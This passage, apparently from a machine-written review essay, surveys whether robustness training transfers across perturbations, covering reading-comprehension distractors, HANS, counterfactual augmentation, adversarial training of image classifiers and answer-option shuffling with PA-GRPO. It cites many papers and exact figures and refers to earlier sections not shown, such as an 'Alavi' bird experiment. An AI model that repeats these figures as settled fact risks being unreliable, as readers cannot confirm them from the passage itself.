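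Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, found better transfer with the same kind of model. They trained it briefly on 700 examples from Jia and Liang's test, then shuffled the sentences in each test paragraph so the distractor could be anywhere. F1 rose by 10.3 points on the original attack and 4.9 on the shuffled one, so the ratio of the shuffled gain to the original gain was 0.47. Training instead on the 500 examples where the model's answers had been most unstable gave a ratio of 0.56. But both methods lowered F1 on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, and the second lowered it more (from 49.8 to 46.9). Chen and Tanrikulu also took their training examples from the test questions and describe no held-out portion, so the model may have partly remembered the answers.

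### Sentences that share words

Language inference gives a sharper test, because the same sentence pattern can appear with either answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a word-overlap test with 30 sentence patterns and 1,000 examples of each. Alavi's rewriting produced a modest gain on it in 2026. In each HANS example, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of the patterns.

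BERT, trained on a standard collection of inference examples called MNLI, was right on 98% of the test examples where the second sentence follows from the first, but only 12% of those where it doesn't. MNLI had encouraged this, because the overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 of its examples and the wrong one in only 261.

Adding 30,000 examples covering all 30 patterns to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%. To check whether it had memorised the patterns, McCoy and colleagues retrained it five times, withholding a different six patterns each time, and tested it on those six. Accuracy on the withheld patterns averaged 64%, compared with 55% before augmentation. If the trained patterns again reached 100%, the transfer ratio is about 0.2. The nine-point average gain combines a rise from 12% to 56% on patterns where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first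 and a fall from 98% to 73% on patterns where it does.

Some of the transfer was real. In one run, the withheld patterns included sentences that begin with an adverb, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", where the rest of the sentence doesn't follow from the whole, and "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", where it does. Before augmentation, BERT labeled nearly all sentences of both kinds "follows". Afterward, it labeled 84% of the first kind and 96% of the second correctly.

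In another run, BERT scored 100% on withheld sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply that the senators ran. In the same run, it scored only 3% on withheld sentences with "because", which do imply the clause after "because". BERT had switched from answering "follows" to answering "does not follow" for sentences of this shape, so the 100% score is not evidence of transfer.

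Results were even worse for passive sentences. When the only passives in training were ones where the second sentence follows from the first, BERT scored 0% on passives where it doesn't. Training only on passives where the second sentence doesn't follow lowered BERT's score on those where it does from 100% before augmentation to 0%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested on an outside set of comparisons, such as one animal being "not more nasty than" another. On the misleading pairs, augmentation raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suspect the difference arose because most sentences in HANS are short. If so, sentence length limited the transfer even though nobody had deliberately made it a feature of the augmentation.

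In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) investigated why BERT fails on HANS by adding one kind of training example. BERT might not have learned enough grammar in pretraining, or the task's training examples might not have required it to use the grammar it had learned. In the second case, a few examples of one construction should also improve accuracy on others. Min and colleagues added as many as 1,215 sentence pairs in which the subject and object trade places to about 297,000 ordinary pairs. Accuracy on the subject–object swaps in HANS rose from 19% to 100%.

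HANS's overlap section includes four other constructions, each with examples of both answers. The last column below averages the accuracies for the two answers, so a model doesn't score higher just by predicting "does not follow" more often.

| Construction | Second sentence doesn't follow | Second sentence follows | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
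| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |

This is good evidence of far transfer for prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Since 405 added examples worked about as well as 1,215, BERT had probably already learned the relevant grammar, much as Alavi's pretrained network could already recognise birds. Training on swaps made BERT worse on passives. Gains were small on the harder patterns, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. On these, accuracy rose from 5% to 23% when the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but fell from 99% to 85% when it does.

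### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this sort of training as a diagnostic. They took a model that failed a challenge set, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and retested it on both the challenge set and the original benchmark. They described three possible outcomes.

| After the extra training | Interpretation | Where it occurred |
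|---|---|---|
| The challenge score catches up and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples | A pointless phrase, "and true is true" or "and false is not true", added to the second sentence |
| Neither score changes much | The model itself has a weakness | Misspelled words; very long first sentences |
| The original score falls | The two sets conflict, or one has shortcuts that the other lacks | Questions about quantities; Jia and Liang's distractors |

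Training on 100 examples with the pointless phrases closed over 90% of the gap for one of the two models tested. Training on 400 examples with Jia and Liang's distractors closed about 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs.

The questions about quantities show why a closed gap can mislead. One model closed the gap with 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the set contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and that 95% of those had the same answer. Three handwritten rules were enough to score above 80%. The drop on the original benchmark was a useful warning that the model might not have learned arithmetic. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that, for questions about tables, training on altered examples similarly improved scores on altered tests and lowered them on the original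 ones.

The most encouraging outcome is also the hardest to interpret, because a model can close the gap equally well by learning to skip the exact words "and true is true" or by learning that an obvious truth adds nothing to a sentence. The original score doesn't distinguish the two, since ordinary sentences don't contain the phrase. The method is reasonable for what Liu and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether the fault lay in the data or the model. To find out what the model learned, they would also have had to change the phrase, as Jia and Liang changed the position and the names.

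### Edits that change the answer

Targeted augmentation needs a list of shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, proposed a method that seems not to need one. They paid people to make meaning-changing perturbations to film reviews, turning negative reviews positive or the reverse without any unnecessary changes.

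Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. The editors had no reason to change those words, so each word now appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review and no longer predicted the label. In principle, the same happens to every shortcut the editors leave alone, including ones nobody has noticed.

Training on edited examples worked well for film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues trained one copy of BERT on 3,400 original reviews and another on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited. The second scored 95.1% on edited reviews, against 86.1% for the first, but scored 1.7 points lower on original ones. It also did better on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%) and Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%).

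For language inference, the benefit largely disappeared. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs. On MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources, this model did better than one trained on only the 1,700 pairs that the editors had started from, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On sentences with "and false is not true" attached, it did worse than the model trained on 1,700 pairs.

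Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a reason in the method itself. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking". The word "two" now appears with both answers, like "horror" in the reviews. But the number of children is part of the meaning, and a model that has learned to ignore it will miss a change from two to three. Under the additive rule, the edits reduce the salience of everything they leave unchanged to zero, including any unchanged part of the core. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that when the edits change too small a part of the core, training on them can be worse than no augmentation.

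One experiment sorted the edits into types and trained on one type at a time. On the inference data, training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on that type from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Accuracy on the five untrained types fell by an average of 6.4 points, a transfer ratio of about −1.5 relative to the 4.4-point gain on the trained type. Because that gain is small and scores varied by several points between runs, the ratio's sign is more reliable than its size.

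The results on their other dataset, BoolQ, are more favourable than their title suggests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on edits that replace single words raised accuracy on that type of edit by 11.6 points and on the other types by 8.2 on average, a ratio of 0.7. Some of the gain on other types occurred because replacing a word is similar to replacing a short phrase. The proportion of edits may matter too. Edits made up half of the inference training data but only 7% of the BoolQ data, and Alavi's simulations also showed smaller losses when only some of the inputs were edited. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't settle whether the proportion matters.

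The way people edited the examples may explain what Huang and colleagues found with negation. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and Joshi and He found that negation was more closely tied to contradiction in the edited inference data than in the original data. When they kept the amount of training data fixed and used more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews, and in some settings the resulting examples worked better than human edits.

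### Small models with low starting scores

Because the experimenters controlled both the training data and the test, they could trace a failure to a particular cue, as Wang and Bansal did with position. It is less clear how far the results apply to current models. BiDAF started at 34.8 on Jia and Liang's attack, and BERT was right on only 12% of the misleading half of HANS. A model that gives almost the same answer to everything can improve a lot on that half by giving the other answer more often, and much of the apparent transfer on HANS came from this shift. A model that already gets 90% of both halves right can't gain much that way.

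These models also learned one task from one dataset. A model benefits from learning a cue such as "the last sentence is never the answer" if every altered example has it, but benefits much less if altered examples are a tiny part of a varied training mix.

Pretraining probably also helps. McCoy and colleagues ran the same withholding experiment on ESIM, an older network trained only on inference examples. Like BERT, it reached 100% when training included every pattern. On withheld patterns, its average accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%, while BERT's rose from 55% to 64%. But two models are not enough to establish a trend. ELECTRA-Small was also pretrained, and it learned the position cue so thoroughly that it became worse at handling a distractor at the front.

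## Image classifiers trained against one kind of distortion

Image researchers can measure exactly how much they have changed a picture, and they can have a computer search for the change that does the most damage. This has let them test transfer between kinds of perturbation more systematically than is possible with text. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial training* is the standard defence. The developer takes some training pictures, searches for the small change to each that most increases the model's error, and updates the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The update changes which alterations do the most damage, so the search starts again with the next pictures. In symbols, training looks for

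$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, $r$ the change, $S$ the set of allowed changes and $L$ the training loss. Targeted augmentation would pick $r$ at random, but here the inner maximum picks the worst. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It calculates which direction of change raises the loss, takes a small step that way, trims anything over the limit and repeats, typically about ten times.

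The limit can take several forms. A picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An $L_\infty$ limit of 4 means that no number may change by more than 4. An $L_1$ limit of 2,000 means that the changes may add up to at most 2,000. Changing every number by 4 meets the $L_\infty$ limit, but the changes add up to 12,288, about six times the $L_1$ limit. Changing seven numbers from 0 to 255 meets the $L_1$ limit, with a total of 1,785, but each change is far over the $L_\infty$ limit. An $L_2$ limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two. A spatial limit lets the attacker shift or rotate the whole picture slightly.

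### A setting where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes. In their setting the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

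If $d$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 2, then $\eta$ is 0.02. One weak feature is nearly useless, since its average is 0.02 above or below zero and it varies by about 1. But the sum of all 10,000 features has an average of +200 or −200 and varies by about 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

An $L_\infty$ attacker who can change each feature by 0.04 can move the average of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02. The weak features then look as they would for the opposite label, while the strong feature hardly changes. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 200. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the $L_\infty$ attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the $L_1$ attack.

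The proof that no classifier does both is short. Take an input whose strong feature looks like a positive example's and whose weak features look like a negative example's. It could be a positive example after the $L_\infty$ attack or a negative example after the $L_1$ attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes them. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to such inputs, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 when the two kinds of feature are the other way round. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

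$$\tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-})$$

which always add up to 1. The average is 50%, no better than answering +1 every time, and a cleverer attacker could only lower it.

Tramèr and Boneh prove almost the same result for $L_\infty$ changes combined with small shifts and rotations. The attacker hides the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to one of $N$ positions. The average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

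These proofs assume that no feature of the data survives both attacks. Real pictures must have some features that do, because people still recognise a dog after either kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real data. The proofs therefore show that a trade-off is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is.

### Digits and small photographs

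Their first experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attacks they had. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the last row, they trained the classifier on whichever of the three attacks did the most damage to each picture.

| Trained against | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_1$ attack | $L_2$ attack | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
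| $L_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| $L_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Transfer between $L_1$ and $L_2$ was good, with a transfer ratio of 0.64 from $L_1$ to $L_2$ and 0.88 in the other direction. The ratio between $L_\infty$ and either of the others was close to zero in both directions. A model trained against all three scored 52.4%. Without any trade-off, it could have reached 71.8%, the lowest score among the three models trained against a single distortion.

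Only part of that shortfall is a real trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of the $L_\infty$-trained network mostly ignored pixel values below 0.3. Nearly all MNIST pixels are pure black or white, and the attacker could change each by at most 0.3, so it could not push black background pixels past the threshold. This thresholding works perfectly against that attack but does not help against one that changes a few pixels by more.

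The same thresholding also made the network look robust to attacks it could not resist. Below the threshold the gradient is almost zero, which gives a search that follows gradients little information about which pixels to change. A gradient-based $L_2$ attack left accuracy at 78.1%, but one that doesn't use gradients cut it to 14.0%. Using only the gradient-based attack would have given a transfer ratio of 0.74 from $L_\infty$ to $L_2$, when the true figure was 0.03. The network trained against all three attacks had also learned thresholding, so the gradient searches used in its training seldom found the $L_1$ and $L_2$ changes that would have fooled it.

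The results on CIFAR-10 don't have this problem. The ordinary network scored zero under both pixel attacks. Training against $L_\infty$ raised accuracy to 71.0% on that attack and 16.4% on $L_1$, a ratio of 0.23. Training against $L_1$ raised it to 66.2% on $L_1$ and 53.4% on $L_\infty$, a ratio of 0.81. Transfer can be far better in one direction than in the other, and $L_\infty$, the more popular choice for training, transferred worse here. Training on both attacks gave 61.1% against an attacker free to choose between them, about five points below the best possible, which is a modest loss compared with the complete conflict in the theorem.

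Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker combine two kinds of change in one picture, using a reduced amount of each. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for the CIFAR-10 network trained on both $L_\infty$ changes and rotations, and from 83.8% to 62.6% for the equivalent MNIST network. Mixing $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy by only three points. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) added random noise to pictures that already carried an adversarial patch, a small area designed to mislead a classifier. The patch's success rate against SqueezeNet, a small network, rose from 58% to over 75%.

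### When stronger training reduced transfer

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, against five types of attack at several strengths, and tested each copy on 32 attacks. The five types were the three pixel limits, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, and elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

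Training against strong elastic distortion generally improved accuracy on that distortion and lowered it on every other type of attack. $L_2$ training transferred much better, with slightly lower accuracy than $L_\infty$ training on $L_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy on all the rest. Kang and colleagues also showed that a badly chosen range of attack strengths can make one attack look harder to resist than another, so they drew conclusions only where the pattern held across strengths.

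In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang and colleagues tested models on six attacks the models had not been trained against, including simulated fog and snow. Each score below is a model's accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack. The transfer ratios therefore use these scores instead of points of accuracy.

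| Strength of $L_\infty$ training | Ordinary accuracy | $L_\infty$ score | Score on six untrained attacks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 | – |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |

Mild training helped a lot against attacks that weren't used in training. Increasing the training strength from 4 to 16 then raised the score on the trained $L_\infty$ attack by 17 points but lowered the score on the others by almost 5. A developer who tracked only the $L_\infty$ score would have kept increasing the strength.

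This decline seems more likely to come from heavy $L_\infty$ training fitting the network to one kind of change than from the fall in ordinary accuracy, which would worsen results on every attack. A model trained against $L_2$ changes scored 50.7 on the untrained attacks, even though its ordinary accuracy of 76.8% was close to that of the model at strength 16. Even at strength 32, the $L_\infty$ model did much better on untrained attacks than the ordinary network did, so the extra training removed some of the transfer without making the model more fragile than it was at the start.

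### Random corruptions

Ordinary distortions, such as camera noise, arise without anyone searching for the worst case. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on randomly distorted photographs in 16 categories, where guessing is right about 6% of the time. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but that training rarely helped with other distortions and sometimes hurt.

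The starkest case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than chance on the other.

Adding more kinds of distortion didn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on the distortions they had trained on but scored between 11% and 14% on the omitted noise, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

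Some networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did improve on a few distortions they hadn't been trained on. However, these networks had trained for twice as long as the single-distortion networks, and a network trained on uniform noise alone for the longer time also improved. As with Khan and L's option shuffling, the effect of extra training could be mistaken for a benefit of the perturbations.

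Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggested that some augmentations transfer because they look like the corruptions they help with. In one test on motion blur, shifting and rotating the training pictures helped, but changing their colours didn't. Their training method sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks very like blur, though no training picture contained blur as such.

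To measure resemblance, they recorded how each kind of edit moved the internal features of a trained network, on average over many pictures. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the edits the method produces, $c$ ranges over examples of the corruption, and $f$ gives the average movement in features. Using the minimum means that one close match is enough, however rare it is in the sample. They compared 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the trained network's error.

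If resemblance matters that much, methods that do well on ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark, should do worse on corruptions unlike those in it. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and matched the two sets in difficulty for an ordinary network. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The table shows how many points of error each method removed.

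| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions | Transfer ratio | Eight of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned set of edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| AugMix (several edits blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.2 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on the benchmark but very differently on the new corruptions. The last column leaves out a checkerboard pattern and a kind of noise that, as Mintun and colleagues concede, resembles one in ImageNet-C. Without those two, AugMix still has a transfer ratio of about 0.35, while AutoAugment's falls nearly to zero. A transfer ratio averaged over ten perturbations can evidently depend largely on one or two of them.

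On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian reduced the average error on the dissimilar set from 27.1% to 23.8% but raised the error on one corruption from 42.9% to 59.5%. Five robust models that didn't depend mainly on augmentation did not perform consistently worse on the new ImageNet corruptions than on the original ones, so the new corruptions were probably not just harder.

A network trained on a mixture of two corruptions resisted one of them well until almost none of the training images contained it. Adding many unrelated edits also did little harm as long as the mix still included a relevant one. These results favour broad augmentation over heavy use of one edit, but the mix still needs something relevant. Geirhos and colleagues' eight distortions apparently included nothing relevant to the noise left out of training.

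### Larger and pretrained networks

The early experiments mostly trained modest networks from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) started from 40 pretrained networks, trained them only against $L_\infty$ changes, and tested them on $L_1$, $L_2$ and ordinary corruptions as well. On two of the six datasets, the best model exceeded 80% accuracy on unaltered images and on every type of distortion. Robustness from $L_\infty$ training transferred much better here than in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, but the datasets and distortion limits differ, and these results come from the best of 80 configurations.

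Robustness seemed to be less specific to one type of perturbation in larger networks. Among networks of 80 to 90 million parameters, models that ranked high on one type tended to rank high on the others, with an average correlation of 0.85. The average correlation was 0.61 for networks of 5 to 10 million parameters. A correlation between rankings doesn't measure how accurate the models are.

The *Guide* also compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a form of consistency training that pairs each picture with its attacked version. TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks. Changes of four brightness levels out of 255 almost never turn one object into another, unlike the edits in Alavi's bird experiment, so TRADES rarely trained networks to treat different objects as the same.

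Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, found a possible reason for transfer between pixel attacks. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the damaging changes of different types point in many directions. After $L_\infty$ training, they concentrated in about 250 of the roughly 3,000 possible directions. The accuracy of such networks was still only about 15% to 20% against an attacker free to use $L_\infty$, $L_2$ or $L_1$. Adding random noise in suitable directions during training made use of this concentration and raised accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points.

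Fine-tuning a classifier on one visible distortion helps it handle some related distortions but not others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) describes a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, half of which had a faint grid of coloured triangles laid over them. On a ten-category task with a denser grid of hexagons at twice the opacity, it scored 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary network and over 93% for people. Versions trained in this way also coped with rotated grids and other shapes, but not with colour schemes missing from their training. A person would call all of these "geometric masks", but the networks had learned to ignore only the shapes, not the colours.

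Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing models without training them on the attacks. When they separated the effects of model size and amount of training data, attacks succeeded about 12.5 percentage points less often with each tenfold increase in size, but only half a point less often with each tenfold increase in data. The models also differed in design, so size may not be the whole cause. Better general-purpose models can still become less fragile to many distortions at once without being trained on them.

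The older problem remains. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still counts augmentation as a dominant approach to random corruptions. The early finding that narrow training gives narrow robustness holds best for small networks trained from scratch. For large pretrained networks, how much robustness transfers depends much more on which perturbations one compares.

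### How close the comparison with language is

Developers who shuffle answer options choose the orderings at random, so their situation is closer to Geirhos's and Mintun's experiments than to adversarial training. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their fog and snow attacks barely affected classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. A trade-off that appears under worst-case changes may therefore hardly matter under ordinary ones.

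Searching for the worst case is also easier for some text perturbations than for others. A tester can try every ordering of four answer options, much as Tramèr and Boneh did with small rotations and shifts, but can't try every rewording of a question. If a search finds no rewording that changes the model's answer, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. The MNIST network shows that these two explanations can be badly confused.

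The impossibility theorem applies poorly to evaluation artifacts. It requires two perturbations, each of which destroys the evidence that the other preserves. Reordering the options and rewording the question both preserve the content, so a model that relies on the content can in principle resist both. The rule for partial coverage, in which the core survives and only shortcuts disappear, better explains what goes wrong when a model fails to resist them.

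The biggest difference is that a small enough pixel limit all but ensures that the right label stays the same, while a limit on the number of changed words does not. Dropping "not" from the fox question changes the right answer by altering one word, whereas the harmless rewording alters nearly all of them. An automatic search for the most damaging rewording will therefore tend to pick ones that change the right answer, because a model that reads them correctly will be marked wrong. If the old labels are kept, these become the faulty training examples that Alavi warned about. Image researchers meet the same problem at larger pixel limits. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which scaling up adversarial training on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fooled people.

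## Language models trained on shuffled answer options

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports the most detailed experiment on shuffling answer options during training. The experiment covers the open models Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba.

### Rewarding the same choice in five orderings

The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program scores each answer. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If a developer only adds shuffled copies of a question, GRPO treats each copy as a separate prompt with its own average.

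Permutation-aware GRPO, or PA-GRPO, uses one average for all the copies. It makes five versions of each four-option question. Four are rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put every option in every position once, and the fifth reverses the original order. The model answers each version eight times. Each of the 40 answers gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the most common choice among the 40, and otherwise loses one. There are also small adjustments for length and format. The strength of the push for or against an answer is

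$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 40 rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times in each of five orderings, always picking the right option in four of them and the same wrong option in the fifth. If we ignore the small adjustments, 32 answers receive 2 points and eight receive −2. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so $A$ is 0.5 for each right answer and −2 for each wrong one. A model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this question, because all eight answers within each ordering receive the same reward.

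The agreement point doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. If most of the 40 answers are the same wrong option, each wrong answer earns −1 + 1 = 0 and each right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, so training doesn't favor the right answer. Doubling the weight on agreement, which the researchers also tried, rewards the wrong majority more than the right minority. In practice this made little difference, and Llama's accuracy on TinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of the exam benchmark MMLU, fell from 67.9% to 66.4%.

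### Gains over all 24 orderings

The researchers took the multiple-choice training questions from MMLU and kept only those on which Llama changed its answer when the options were reordered. Like Robinson and colleagues, they measured consistency by how often a model gives its most frequent choice across all 24 orderings. On TinyMMLU, Llama's consistency rose from 68.9% to 81.9%, but the untrained model answered directly while the trained one reasoned first. The gains are smaller when both models use the same answering method.

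| Llama-3.1-8B on TinyMMLU | Untrained | Trained with PA-GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 68.9% | 77.9% | 9.0 |
| Reasons first | 74.3% | 81.9% | 7.6 |

Ordinary GRPO on shuffled questions reached 77.9%, so comparing rewards across orderings and rewarding agreement added about four points. The gain was 4.9 points for Qwen3-8B and only 0.4 for Qwen3-32B, which had already reached 91.4% with ordinary GRPO.

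None of these comparisons includes a model trained on the same questions without shuffling, the control that Khan and L used for Laya. Llama's accuracy when reasoning also rose, from 62.4% to 67.9%. If models are sensitive to order mainly when they are unsure, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed, practice on exam questions could explain some of the gain in consistency.

The result is still good evidence of near transfer, because 19 of the 24 test orderings never appeared in training. Training on all 24 made the majority choice correct on only two more TinyMMLU questions, raising the share from 75% to 77%. The rotations had already put every option in every position, which helped. The researchers also trained the models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Training included both possible orders, so those gains show transfer to new material but not to new orderings.

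In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test that counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering of the options. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school science questions (ARC) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA).

| Training | ARC, usual order | ARC, every ordering | MedMCQA, usual order | MedMCQA, every ordering |
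|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Usual order only | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| All orderings | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

On ARC, training on all orderings also raised ordinary accuracy substantially, perhaps because the shuffled copies gave the model many more training examples. MedMCQA gives a cleaner comparison because ordinary accuracy rose by less than two points while accuracy over every ordering rose by almost 12, so the model had mostly become less sensitive to order. Yet on both benchmarks, a gap of about 20 points between the two accuracies remained after training on every ordering.

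Current large models start out less sensitive to the position of the right answer, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason step by step and varied which letter marked the right answer. In English, accuracy varied by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

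### Changing letters and positions separately

During PA-GRPO training, the first option was always labelled A, so an option's letter and position always changed together. After training, the researchers changed them one at a time. The versions with two options are shown below.

| Version | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. hen house | B. mountains |
| Both change, as in training | A. mountains | B. hen house |
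| Only letters change | B. hen house | A. mountains |
| Only order changes | B. mountains | A. hen house |

The next table shows how consistent the trained Llama model is under each kind of change. In the first four benchmarks, the model compares two responses, so its consistency is the share of pairs for which it makes the same choice in both versions. Questions in the other three benchmarks have four options.

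| Benchmark | Both change | Only letters | Only order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| RewardBench | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| GPQA | 57.2% | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.9% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 81.9% | 83.8% | 80.5% |

On PreferenceBench, the model was much less consistent when only the letters or only the order changed than when both did. Under Alavi's additive rule, this could happen because A always came first in training. A model could favour the letter A and disfavour the first position by the same amount, so that the two biases cancelled in every training example. Changing only one feature would then expose them. Alternatively, the model may have been less consistent because B was listed before A, which never happened in training. Neither explanation accounts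 for the difference between PreferenceBench and the other six benchmarks, where consistency was always higher when only the letters changed than when both did.

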